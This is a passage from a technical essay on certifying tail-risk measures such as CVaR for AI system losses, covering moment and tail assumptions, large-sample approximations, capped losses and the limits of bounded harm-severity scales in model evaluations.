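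In the paper's smallest example, a high-risk case loses λ and a low-risk case loses λ/2, where λ is at most 1. The direction of the settings is reversed here, so a larger λ is riskier. The target is 0.5, and the calibration sample consists of two low-risk cases. The original rule with B = 1 gives λ = 0.5, and the version that uses λ as the ceiling instead gives λ = 0.75.

Suppose the next case is high-risk. When it is held out, it loses 0.75. When either low-risk case is held out, the remaining pair includes the high-risk case, so the rule allows only λ = 0.6 and the held-out case loses 0.3. The three losses add up to 1.35, which is 0.15 below the allowance of 1.5. Splitting that 0.15 equally lets each case lose 0.05 more, so λ can rise to 0.80. A low-risk next case would permit a higher setting, so the new choice is the lower of the two, 0.80. Repeating the procedure brings λ towards 0.875.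 For convex losses on a continuous range of settings, Bai and Ramdas prove that the repeated procedure converges to a rule that no valid rule can improve on for one sample without being more cautious on another.

One test of the method used an image classifier that can answer with one of 100 classes, a group of five classes or all 100. With 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, the original rule had an average loss of 14.21%. After 500 rounds of improvement, the loss was 14.95% and the average answer had shrunk from 10.77 classes to 8.92. The first 50 rounds produced at least 95% of the gain. The same procedure should work for CVaR with a fixed t, since the transformed loss is also bounded and rises with λ.

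The improved rule still assumes that every loss is between 0 and B, and the developer must also know how large a loss each possible next case could cause at each setting. The argument with one dangerous case among 1,001 also applies to this rule. If every loss in the sample is zero, no rule that is valid for every exchangeable sequence can choose a setting where the largest possible loss exceeds (n+1)α.

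## Replacing the maximum with an assumption about the tail

A developer who cannot name a maximum loss could instead limit the effect of losses that the sample misses by assuming a limit on some average, such as the average squared loss, or by assuming that the tail follows a particular formula. Either assumption can give a finite certificate for CVaR, but the certificate is only as reliable as the assumption. Developers also use approximations that become exact as the sample grows, but these guarantee nothing at any particular sample size.

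### A limit on a moment

The p-th moment of a loss is E[X^p], the average of its p-th power. Suppose losses are never negative and the developer knows that E[X^p] ≤ u for some p above 1. The p-th power of an average of such losses is at most the average of their p-th powers. For the quantiles above level β, this means

CVaR(β)^p ≤ 1/(1−β) × ∫ Q(s)^p ds, with s running from β to 1

Over all levels, the integral equals E[X^p], so the part above β is at most u. Therefore

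CVaR(β) ≤ (u/(1−β))^(1/p)

This bound needs no data. If E[X²] ≤ 100, then CVaR at 0.99 is at most 100. A loss that equals 100 in 1% of outputs and 0 otherwise reaches that limit.

A sample lowers the bound. In the running example, the developer has 1,000 losses, the largest is 10, and the unseen mass q is 0.299% at 95% confidence. By the same argument, with q in place of 1−β, the average of the quantiles in the top q is at most (u/q)^(1/p). These levels make up a share q/(1−β) of the tail, so they add at most

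u^(1/p) × q^(1−1/p) / (1−β)

to CVaR, whereas a ceiling would let them add qB/(1−β). With p = 2 and u = 100, they add at most 54.7. The levels between 0.99 and 0.997 add at most another 7.0, so the certificate is 61.7.

For this sample, assuming E[X²] ≤ 100 gives the same bound as a ceiling of 183, which is the square root of 100/0.00299. The equivalent ceiling rises as the sample grows, reaching about 1,830 with 100,000 losses, because a rarer loss can be larger without breaking the limit on E[X²]. More data therefore helps less than it does with a fixed ceiling. To bring the contribution of unseen losses below 1, the developer needs about 3 million losses, compared with 300,000 for a ceiling of 1,000.

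The next table compares several assumptions. In each moment row, the p-th root of the limit is about 10, so each moment assumption is stronger than the one above it.

| Assumption | Largest possible CVaR at 0.99 without data | Most that unseen losses can add, n = 1,000 | Most that unseen losses can add, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[X] ≤ 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| E[X^1.1] ≤ 12.6 | 658 | 590 | 388 |
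| E[X^1.5] ≤ 31.6 | 215 | 144 | 31 |
| E[X²] ≤ 100 | 100 | 55 | 5.5 |
| E[X⁴] ≤ 10,000 | 32 | 13 | 0.4 |
| X ≤ 100 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

The first row shows why p must exceed 1. A limit on the mean bounds CVaR, but the whole mean could come from losses too rare to appear in any given sample, so more data does not reduce their possible contribution.

As with a ceiling, no valid method can improve on these contributions when every sampled loss is zero. The same argument works with a loss that equals (u/q)^(1/p) with probability just below q and 0 otherwise, because that loss satisfies the moment assumption.

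### Using the whole sample

The bound above uses only the largest loss. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, restate an inequality by Gholamali Aminian that uses the sample average instead. For non-negative losses with E[X^p] ≤ u and p between 1 and 2, it implies that

P(true mean − sample average > ε) ≤ exp(−((p−1)/p) × n × ε^(p/(p−1)) / u^(1/(p−1)))

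This holds even when the variance is infinite, which is possible if p is below 2. One huge loss can raise the sample average far above the true mean, but that only makes a certificate too high. The average falls far below the true mean only if the sample has too few large losses, and the moment assumption limits how much those losses can contribute to the mean. Eshima and colleagues extend the result to other functions of the sample and to bounds that cover a whole class of models at once.

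For p = 2, the developer adds a margin of √(2u ln(1/δ)/n) to the sample average, or 0.77 in the running example. To certify CVaR, they fix a non-negative cut-off t in advance and apply the inequality to the excess losses (X−t)+, which satisfy the same moment limit. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then divides the margin by 0.01, giving 77. With t = 7 and the earlier sample whose four largest losses are 10, 9, 8 and 8, the certificate is 85, which is worse than the 61.7 obtained from the largest loss alone. In a much larger sample, this certificate can be better than the one based on the largest loss, because the sample maximum may be far above the average tail loss.

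Prashanth and colleagues use a moment assumption to estimate CVaR when the tail is heavy. They number the losses in the order of collection and give each one its own cut-off:

Bᵢ = (u × i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p)

The estimator then adds up the losses that are at least the sample's VaR and at most their own cut-off, and divides the sum by n(1−β). With u = 100 and p = 2, the cut-off starts at 5.8 for the first loss and reaches 183 for the thousandth. Discarding very large losses keeps any one of them from dominating the estimate. It also biases the estimate, but the rising cut-offs let this bias shrink as the sample grows. The target is still the CVaR of the original loss.

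For continuous losses with a strictly increasing distribution function, they prove that

P(|estimate − CVaR| > ε) ≤ 8 exp(−c × n × ((1−β)ε)^(p/(p−1)))

When p = 2, the exponent on ε is 2, so halving the error takes four times as many losses. It takes eight times as many when p = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many when p = 1.1.

The developer cannot turn this inequality into a certificate because c is unknown, as with the similar inequality for VaR. The proof gives one part of the error explicitly, 5u^(1/p)(ln(1/δ)/n)^(1−1/p)/(1−β). In the running example that part is 274, while the moment assumption alone limits CVaR to 100. Prashanth and colleagues wanted the result in order to show that an algorithm can identify the option with the lowest CVaR from a limited number of trials. Knowing how fast the error shrinks is useful for that even if the constant is unknown.

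Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study the related problem of training a model to have a low CVaR. They also assume a known limit on a moment of order p between 1 and 2. Under this assumption, they find that the gap between the chosen model and the best one shrinks like n^(−(1−1/p)), and they prove that no learning method can achieve a faster rate. They also show that one extreme observation can change which model looks best, even when the models' true CVaRs are well separated.

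Mulumudi and colleagues' inequality for a single fixed model does not give a certificate, because it limits only how far the sample CVaR can be above the true value. As printed, it also fails for the ordinary sample CVaR. For example, if a loss is 10,000 with probability 1 in 20,000 and 0 otherwise, then E[X^1.5] = 50 and the CVaR at 0.99 is 50. The inequality implies that the sample CVaR exceeds the true value by more than 428 in at most 4% of samples of 1,000. But 4.9% of such samples contain a loss of 10,000, which makes the sample CVaR at least 1,000. Mulumudi and colleagues also propose truncated estimates, which limit the influence of such a loss.

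### Assuming a light tail

A stronger assumption limits all moments together. A loss with mean μ is σ-sub-Gaussian if

E[exp(λ(X−μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ

The tail of a sub-Gaussian loss shrinks at least as fast as that of a normal distribution. A sub-exponential loss has to satisfy the sub-Gaussian inequality only for λ between −1/b and 1/b, so its tail can be heavier, like that of an exponential distribution. The developer must know σ in both cases, and also b for a sub-exponential loss.

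The earlier argument also works with exponentials in place of powers. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the average of the quantiles in the top q is at most μ + σ√(2 ln(1/q)). If σ = 10, this bound is μ + 34 for the unseen mass in the running example, and the certificate for CVaR is about 20. The developer does not need to know μ, because the same sample and assumption bound μ by about 10. If the loss is only sub-exponential, with σ and b both equal to 10, the certificate is about 29.

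Published bounds for the sample CVaR are much looser at this sample size. Kolla and colleagues gave the first ones for sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential losses, but they limit the chance that the sample CVaR is too high, and their constants depend on the density near VaR. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved a bound in the right direction with explicit constants. Its main term is

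σ/(1−β) × √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

and a second term depends on how far the sample's tail cut-off is from the true mean. The whole bound can fail with probability 2δ, so a 95% certificate requires δ = 0.025. With σ = 10 and 1,000 losses, the main term is 86. Yet the sub-Gaussian assumption alone says that CVaR at 0.99 is at most 30 above the mean. A formula that contains the data is not necessarily better than the assumption behind it.

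*Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for the mean, assuming a known upper limit s on the sub-Gaussian parameter. The usual interval has a width proportional to s, even if the losses vary much less than s allows. The paper's interval uses the observed variation, and s affects its width less as the sample grows. With 1,000 observations and s = 1, the paper's intervals were about 0.77 times as wide as the usual ones when the true standard deviation was 0.5 and 0.63 times as wide when it was 0.25, but slightly wider when it was 1.

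Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada get similar results from a known upper limit on any central moment of order above 2. A central moment measures distance from the mean. If E[X^p] ≤ u, the p-th central moment of the excess loss (X−t)+ is at most 2u, so a developer could use this method for CVaR with a fixed t. In large samples, the assumed value of u has little effect on the certificate, but the certificate is invalid if u is too low.

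### Assuming that losses are not too rare

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for adjusting a system until an upper bound on its expected loss meets a target. For unbounded losses, the method assumes a known limit on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

This limit is a ratio, so it does not depend on the units of the loss. In the earlier damage example, 990 of 1,000 agent runs do no damage and ten do $10,000 each. If the developer knows that the coefficient of variation is at most 10, the 95% upper bound on mean damage is about $302 a run. With a ceiling of $10,000 instead, Gaffke's method gave $169.

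The assumption rules out rare losses, though it does not directly limit their size. If only a share ε of outputs have a nonzero loss, the coefficient of variation is at least √(1/ε − 1). Limiting the coefficient to 10 therefore implies that at least one output in 101 causes some harm. After 1,000 harmless outputs, the bound is exactly zero because the assumption has excluded every system that does harm only once in 10,000 outputs, so a developer worried about rare disasters should not accept the assumption.

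For CVaR, the excess over a cut-off near Q(0.99) is positive in only about 1% of outputs, so the excess has a coefficient of variation of at least about 10. An upper limit of 10 on this coefficient would hold only if the excess were nearly the same in all of those outputs.

Bates and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio from the sample if it is unknown. In their simulations, the resulting bound held often enough for all six distributions they tried. One of these, the square of a t-distributed variable with four degrees of freedom, has infinite variance, so the theorem does not apply to it. The bound still held often enough there because it is loose.

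Estimating the coefficient of variation from a sample fails when the sample misses rare, very large losses. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5, except that one output in 100,000 has a loss of a billion, the true coefficient of variation is about 316. About 99% of samples of 1,000 outputs contain no such loss. In those samples, the estimate is about 0.58 and the upper bound on the mean is about 2.7, while the true mean is about 10,000.

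### Why the data cannot confirm the assumption

A moment is also a mean. For example, E[X²] is the mean of the squared loss. The squared loss has no known maximum either, so by the impossibility proof we cannot bound E[X²] from above using the data alone.

Scores spread evenly between 0 and 5 have an average square of 8.3, well below 100. Adding a loss of a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average square to about 10 million, and 99% of samples of 1,000 would not include that loss. A developer could certify E[X²] by assuming a limit on E[X⁴], but E[X⁴] is also a mean that a rare loss missing from the sample can raise. The parameter σ is no easier to confirm, because σ² is at least the variance, which such a loss can also raise.

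Data can provide evidence against these assumptions. If E[X²] ≤ 100, then by Markov's inequality the chance that any of 1,000 losses exceeds 1,414 is at most 5%, so a single larger loss would be good evidence against the assumption. The lower bounds for means described earlier give more sensitive tests. Passing such a test does not show that the assumption is true.

The number u must therefore come from knowledge of the system, and it is hard to see what knowledge would supply it. An agent's design may show that it cannot spend more than its account holds, which puts a ceiling on its losses. But to show that its average squared loss is at most 100 without any limit on single losses, a developer would have to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse, and few developers know that about their systems.

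### Fitting a formula to the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a formula for the whole tail. For a broad class of distributions, losses above a high threshold w approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − w > y, given X > w) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the scale, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If the formula is exact, VaR is at least w and ξ is below 1, then

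CVaR(β) = (VaR(β) + s − ξw) / (1−ξ)

If ξ is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite.

The simplest case is a Pareto loss with index a, where P(X > x) = x^(−a) for every x above 1. Its shape parameter is ξ = 1/a, its VaR is (1−β)^(−1/a), and its CVaR is a/(a−1) times its VaR.

| Pareto index | VaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 724 |
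| 1 or less | 100 or more | infinite |

As the index falls from 2 to 1.1, VaR rises less than sevenfold but CVaR rises 36-fold. The formula can also be much more precise than a limit based on a moment. For an index of 2, even a developer who knew every finite moment exactly and chose the best p would get a limit of about 46 from the moment formula with no data.

The developer still has to estimate the index from the few losses in the tail. Suppose losses above w follow the Pareto formula exactly, and 50 of 1,000 losses are above w. At 95% confidence, the lowest plausible index is about 0.78 times the usual estimate, so an estimate of 2 means the index could be as low as 1.56. If the true share of losses above w is exactly 5%, lowering the index from 2 to 1.56 raises CVaR from 4.5w to 7.8w. If the estimate is below about 1.28, the developer cannot rule out an index of 1, so the certificate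 is infinite.

When the lower limit on the index is above 1, the certificate is finite without the developer supplying a maximum or a moment. It depends instead on the formula's assumption that losses too rare to appear in the sample follow the same curve as those that do. An enormous loss occurring once in 100,000 outputs would violate this assumption but be absent from 99% of samples of 1,000, so no test of fit on those samples can reliably detect it. The mathematical theory does not rule out such a loss either, because it describes what happens as w rises without limit and does not specify how high w must be.

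Extrapolating from moderate losses to extreme ones is more convincing when the same process produces both, as with river levels. An AI agent's ordinary losses might come from wasting computing time, while its worst ones come from deleting a production database. Knowing how often the agent wastes computing time is then little help in predicting losses from deleted databases.

A fitted shape ξ below zero implies a maximum loss of w − s/ξ, but this estimate from the same sample does not provide a certified ceiling B. The data alone cannot certify an upper limit on the largest possible loss.

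### Large-sample approximations

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* avoids both a ceiling and a tail formula by using L-statistics, which are weighted sums of ranked losses. The sample CVaR is one example. In large samples its error is approximately normal, which suggests the upper bound

sample CVaR + z × v/√n

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. To calculate v, the developer raises every loss below the sample's β-quantile to that quantile, takes the standard deviation of the results and divides it by 1−β.

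Suppose that in the running example the four largest losses are 10, 9, 8 and 8, and the next seven are all 7. The sample CVaR is 7.7 and the margin is 0.6, so the upper bound is 8.3. For a sample like this, Gaffke's method with a cut-off of 7 and a ceiling of 100 gave a bound of 35.5.

The theorem behind the new formula assumes that losses lie between two fixed numbers, which the paper describes as a simplification that a more involved proof could relax. The formula itself does not include the ceiling B, so the bound is 8.3 whether B is 10 or a billion. But as shown earlier, if losses can reach 1,000, a valid certificate must be at least 69 in at least 90% of samples, even for a system whose own losses never exceed 10.

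The two results are consistent because the paper's theorem is only asymptotic, although the introduction claims finite-sample guarantees. For each distribution, the probability of meeting the target is at least 1−δ in the limit as n grows. The sample size needed to get close to that limit depends on the unknown distribution, as with the law of large numbers.

The table shows how often the nominal 95% bound on CVaR at 0.99 is correct for the earlier example, a loss that is M once in 100,000 outputs and 0 otherwise. The figures are the same for every M.

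| Number of sampled losses | Samples in which the bound is correct |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% |
| 10,000,000 | 94% |

The figures approach 95%, as the theorem implies. Smoothing the distribution slightly would satisfy the theorem's other conditions and barely change the table. But if the loss were ten times rarer, the developer would need a sample ten times as large to reach each percentage. For any fixed sample size, some bounded distribution makes the bound almost always wrong. A certificate must work for every permitted distribution at the developer's own n, but the theorem guarantees only a limit for each distribution separately.

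Statisticians can bound the error of a normal approximation at a fixed sample size, but only with more information about the tail. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada describe a confidence interval for the mean, by Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, that accounts for this error but requires a known upper bound on kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. The loss in the table has a kurtosis of about 100,000, and a loss ten times rarer would have a kurtosis of about a million. A bound on kurtosis therefore excludes losses that are too rare, as a bound on the coefficient of variation does.

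### How the approximation performs in experiments

*Conformal Tail Risk Control* tests the method on toxic text. Llama 2 7B, a language model, wrote 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and up to 32 per prompt were kept after filtering for quality and variety. The method removes every response whose automatic score is at or above a threshold, and the loss is the worst human toxicity rating among those that remain. It picks the highest threshold for which the upper bound on CVaR meets the target at that threshold and at every lower one. If no response remains, the system declines to answer.

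The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The cheap scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data for the experiment, and their rank correlation with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The experiment used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and CVaR levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

The average CVaR on the test prompts was below the target for the L-statistics method and for two distribution-free methods, one based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and the other on Berk–Jones. The L-statistics method came closest to the target and needed the fewest attempts to find an acceptable response, and its advantage grew with the CVaR level. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz method assigns the maximum score to the top 1.75% of quantile levels, which is 3.5%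 of the tail at CVaR level 0.5 but 17.5% at level 0.9. A better match between the easily obtained scores and the ratings also reduced the number of attempts.

These results give little evidence about whether the bound holds 95% of the time, because the researchers repeated the L-statistics experiment only 15 times and reported averages. The experiment also suits a normal approximation, since toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1 and, even at level 0.9, 600 of the 6,000 prompts are in the tail.

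Shi and colleagues compared their occupancy method with L-statistics, a large-sample method, using only 200 calibration losses. On all three tasks, L-statistics met the target in about 84% of trials instead of the intended 90%. They conclude that it lacks valid control when the calibration sample is small.

Most of the shortfall probably comes from how the experiment measured success. L-statistics is meant to control the CVaR of the whole distribution, but the experiment checked the CVaR of a batch of 500 test losses, which varies by chance. Even if the normal approximation were perfect, a batch of that size would meet the target only about 86% of the time. That leaves about two percentage points unexplained, not much more than the statistical noise in 1,000 trials.

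Bates and colleagues provide stronger evidence against relying on a normal approximation, because their simulations compared bounds on the mean with the true mean in a million samples per setting. They report that for heavy-tailed losses the normal bound "drastically undercovers", meaning it is too low far more often than it should be. It also failed for some losses between 0 and 1 when the mean was small. They recommend it only for moderately large samples of losses that the developer believes to be light-tailed, a belief the sample cannot confirm.

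## Capped losses and bounded severity scores

A developer who has no ceiling on the loss X and no believable assumption about its tail can still certify a tail average by changing the loss. They pick a cap c and count every loss above c as c. The capped loss, min(X, c), never exceeds c, so every method that needs a ceiling works on it without any assumption about X.

In the running example, where the largest of 1,000 losses is 10, the simplest ceiling formula gives about 37 for a cap of 100, the same as for a known ceiling of 100. But with a cap, 37 bounds only the CVaR of the capped loss, unless the actual loss is known never to exceed 100.

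Unlike the rising cut-offs that Prashanth and colleagues use, a fixed cap changes the target permanently.

### What the cap leaves out

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows how far apart the two CVaRs can be. For any cut-off t no higher than c,

(X−t)+ = (min(X, c)−t)+ + (X−c)+

If X is at most c, the last term is zero and the other two are equal. If X is above c, the equation becomes X−t = (c−t) + (X−c). Now average both sides, divide by 1−β and add t. If t is the β-quantile of the capped loss, the capped part of the right-hand side is exactly the capped CVaR. The left-hand side is at least CVaR(X), as it is for every t. Therefore

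CVaR(X) ≤ CVaR(min(X, c)) + E[(X−c)+]/(1−β)

The two sides are equal whenever Q(β) is at most c. This is usually true, since few people would set a cap below the VaR.

The last term is the average excess over the cap, multiplied by 100 when β = 0.99. The excess is a non-negative loss with no known maximum, so data alone cannot give an upper bound on its mean. The developer can therefore certify the capped part of CVaR, but certifying the rest requires an assumption about the tail.

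The table uses the earlier system, whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5 except for a loss of size M once in 100,000 outputs. The cap is 100 and β is 0.99.

| M | Capped CVaR | Left out | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.07 | 0 | 5.07 |
| 1,000 | 5.07 | 0.9 | 5.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.07 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.07 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,005 |

A higher cap excludes less of the loss but raises the certified bound. In the running example, the bound is 7.0 + 0.299c for any cap c of at least 10, so a cap of 10,000 gives a bound of about 3,000.

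### Reporting the capped average with a frequency

The bound of 37 depends on one event, which has a probability of at least 95%: the quantile at level 0.997 is no higher than the sample maximum. When that event occurs, it is also true that no more than 0.3% of outputs have a loss above 10. The developer can therefore report two findings from the same sample and be 95% confident that both are correct, without dividing δ between them:

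- At most 0.3% of outputs have a loss above 10.
- If every loss above 100 counts as 100, the worst 1% of outputs average at most 37.

The event does not involve c, so the bound 7.0 + 0.299c holds for all caps from 10 upwards at once, and a reader who dislikes the developer's cap can substitute another. (Gaffke's method gives a slightly lower bound, but the developer has to fix the cap and the cut-off in advance.)

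Reporting both findings is honest because it shows readers what is missing and lets them supply it. On the same event, the true CVaR is at most 7.0 plus 0.299 times the average loss in the worst 0.3% of outputs. This bound is about 3,000 for a reader who thinks that average could be 10,000, and 37 for one who knows that a spending limit caps every loss at 100.

The capped average can mislead when reported alone, most obviously when someone repeats "CVaR at most 37" without mentioning the cap. It can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one agent loses $150 in 1% of runs, another loses $100,000 in 0.5% of runs, and neither loses anything otherwise. With a cap of $100, their CVaRs at 0.99 are $100 and $50, so the second agent looks safer, but their true CVaRs are $150 and $50,000.

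### Dropping the top of the distribution

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to average only the quantiles between two levels, a measure known in finance as range value-at-risk. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) describes this measure as similar to VaR when the range is narrow and to expected shortfall when it is wide.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, with a VaR of $8.9 million and an expected shortfall of $9.3 million at the 99% level. They then added one more loss and varied its size. As the added loss grew, its effect on VaR soon stopped growing, while its effect on expected shortfall kept growing in proportion to the loss. They proved that the usual sample estimate of a weighted-quantile measure is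 robust if the measure gives no weight to quantile levels near 0 or 1, a condition that no subadditive measure in that family meets.

Statisticians measure this kind of stability by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that could move an estimate without limit if replaced with arbitrary values. The formulas in *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) give a breakdown point of 1% for VaR at 0.99, 0.3% for the average of quantiles between 0.99 and 0.997, and zero for CVaR. A bank that worries about typing errors in its price data would want a high breakdown point. In a safety certificate, though, the most extreme 0.3% of losses may be real disasters, which a measure that ignores errors in that share of the data would also ignore.

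If the excluded share is smaller than 1/n, the estimate can be very close to sample expected shortfall. Cont and colleagues call the two indistinguishable, which is slightly too strong because the estimate gives the largest loss less weight. For the earlier sample whose largest losses are 10, 9, 8 and 8, followed by several 7s, the sample CVaR at 0.99 is 7.70, and the average of the sample quantiles between 0.99 and 0.9999 is 7.68. The true values can still be far apart. For the system with a loss of a billion once in 100,000 outputs, the interval average is below 5 and the CVaR is about a million.

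The interval up to 0.9999 would not help the developer anyway, because with 1,000 losses, the developer can certify quantiles only up to level 0.997. Stopping at that level leaves out almost a third of the worst 1% but gives a much tighter guarantee. In the photograph experiment by Snell and colleagues, the best guarantee for an interval average was 0.182, against an actual value of 0.137. For CVaR, the best guarantee was about twice the actual value.

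A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest losses and averages the rest. A winsorized mean instead replaces those losses with the largest one that remains, which caps losses at a level chosen from the data. Both can completely hide rare losses. In the earlier damage example, where only ten of 1,000 agent runs cause damage, the ordinary average is $100 a run, but trimming or winsorizing the top 1% reduces it to zero.

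These measures become more dangerous when a developer optimizes them. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, considered an investor who models losses with a Pareto distribution and minimizes either VaR or expected shortfall, subject to a budget. If the true tail is slightly heavier than the model's, the position chosen for its low VaR has a far higher VaR than the investor expected, while the expected shortfall of the position chosen on that measure barely changes. The best way to lower VaR is to put all the tail risk on an event just too improbable to affect it, so a small error in the estimated probability is enough to expose the investor to the whole loss. The interval average similarly ignores losses above its upper level, so a developer who tunes a system to reduce it has no incentive to prevent disasters that occur in fewer than 0.3%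 of outputs.

### Taking logarithms

Analysts often take the logarithm of a loss that ranges over many orders of magnitude. This is harmless for a quantile, because the bound converts back exactly. For example, a bound of 4 on a quantile of the base-10 logarithm of a dollar loss becomes a bound of $10,000 on the same quantile of the loss.

An average does not convert back in this way. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so converting back a mean logarithm gives a number at or below the true mean. Suppose 99% of agent runs cost $1 and the other 1% cost $1,000,000. The mean cost is about $10,001, but the mean base-10 logarithm is about 0.06, which converts back to $1.15. The same is true of CVaR, which is an average over the tail. If half of the worst 1% of runs cost $100 and the other half cost $1,000,000, their logarithms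 average 4, which converts back to $10,000, while the true CVaR is $500,050.

Even a perfect certificate for the mean logarithm would therefore not bound the mean loss. An analyst can get a bound by assuming a shape for the distribution. If the natural logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean loss is exp(σ²/2) times the converted value. That factor is about 7 for σ = 2, 90 for σ = 3 and 3,000 for σ = 4. The result depends heavily on σ, and also on the normal curve still holding for losses too rare to appear in the sample.

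The mean logarithm of an unbounded loss is no easier to certify, because the logarithm is also unbounded and the impossibility theorem still applies. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of large losses, but only a cap or another bounded transformation gives the loss an upper bound.

### A severity scale is a cap chosen by its designer

Most evaluations of language models score harm on a bounded scale. The scale's designer decides which harms get the top score, and anything worse gets that score too. This has the same effect as capping losses, but the scores alone don't show how much worse a harm was. A developer who instead records losses in dollars and caps them later can still check how far they exceeded the cap.

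Toxicity scores are a simple case. Up to ten people labelled each of the two million online comments in the Jigsaw dataset, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* suggests averaging such ratings to get a loss. If each person answers only yes or no, the average measures the share of people who consider a comment toxic, so an insult and a credible death threat both score 1 if everyone agrees that they are toxic. The paper adds that text scoring 0.85 might be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research.

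Several of the earlier experiments used the share of true cases that a model misses as the loss. This share also cannot exceed 1, but that does not limit the harm. A model that misses every pixel of a tiny, harmless polyp has the same loss as one that misses every pixel of a large cancer.

Harm rubrics describe each level in words. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores medical answers from 0 for no potential harm to 5 for advice that is life-threatening if someone acts on it without supervision. Advice that endangers one patient and a hospital protocol that endangers hundreds would both score 5. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the safety of advice on health and money from 1 for highly dangerous to 7 for exceptionally safe. Advice that could make someone lose their savings and advice that could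 kill them could both score 1. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, uses scores from 0 to 10 and places all lethal or catastrophic outcomes from 7 to 10.

Adding levels to a severity scale does not necessarily help, because harms of very different sizes can get the same score even below the top level. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of AI agents from L0 to L6. An action that reaches another person or an external address is L4, and one that gives someone new access is L5. The levels describe the kind of effect, not its size, so emailing an attacker one calendar entry and emailing them a company's entire customer database are both L4.

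A certificate for the score remains valid when the score saturates. Suppose that the highest of 1,000 medical answers scores 3 on the scale from 0 to 5. Then, with 95% confidence, the worst 1% of answers average at most 0.701 × 3 + 0.299 × 5, or 3.6. The sample is still consistent with almost 0.3% of answers being life-threatening, even though a score of 3.6 suggests harm between moderate and high. The scale also puts no limit on how many people each of those answers could harm.

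### Averages depend on the spacing between levels

The levels of a harm rubric are ordered, but their numbers are only labels. Averaging those numbers treats the step from mild to moderate harm as equal to the step from serious to life-threatening harm, although nothing in the medical rubric implies that they are equal.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of one system's answers all score 4 (serious or lasting harm). In another system's worst 1%, half score 2 (mild, reversible harm) and half score 5 (life-threatening). The table compares the two systems' CVaRs at level 0.99 under the original scores and under scores that rise tenfold at each step, which rank the severities in the same order.

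| Labels for levels 0 to 5 | CVaR, all at level 4 | CVaR, half at level 2 and half at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,005 |

The second system looks safer under the first set of labels and less safe under the second. Collecting more answers would not resolve this disagreement. A quantile, however, falls at the same severity level under either set of labels. The 0.998 quantile, for example, is level 4 for the first system and level 5 for the second.

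Researchers have argued about averaging ordinal scores for almost a century, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026). Some defend it for scores that combine many survey questions, because the usual methods are robust enough. Researchers agree much more widely that analysts should not treat answers to a single question as evenly spaced numbers, and a harm rating is usually the answer to a single question. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced, as leaderboards routinely do, can reverse estimated effects. It recommends a statistical model that estimates the distances between levels and adjusts for each rater's strictness.

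Whether a model passes can depend on how strict the raters are. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts scored harmful responses for innovation from 0 to 25. They ranked the responses similarly, but their average scores were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8. If the limit on the average were 5, the model would pass on two experts' scores and fail on the third's.

An average can also hide the tail. *MME-Safety* reports the average severity of harmful responses, multiplied by ten. Qwen3VL-235B's score of 60.6 could mean that nearly all its harmful responses caused irreversible but non-lethal harm, or that about half scored 2 and the rest scored 10. *MME-Safety* also reports how often each model responds harmfully, but that rate does not distinguish between the two cases.

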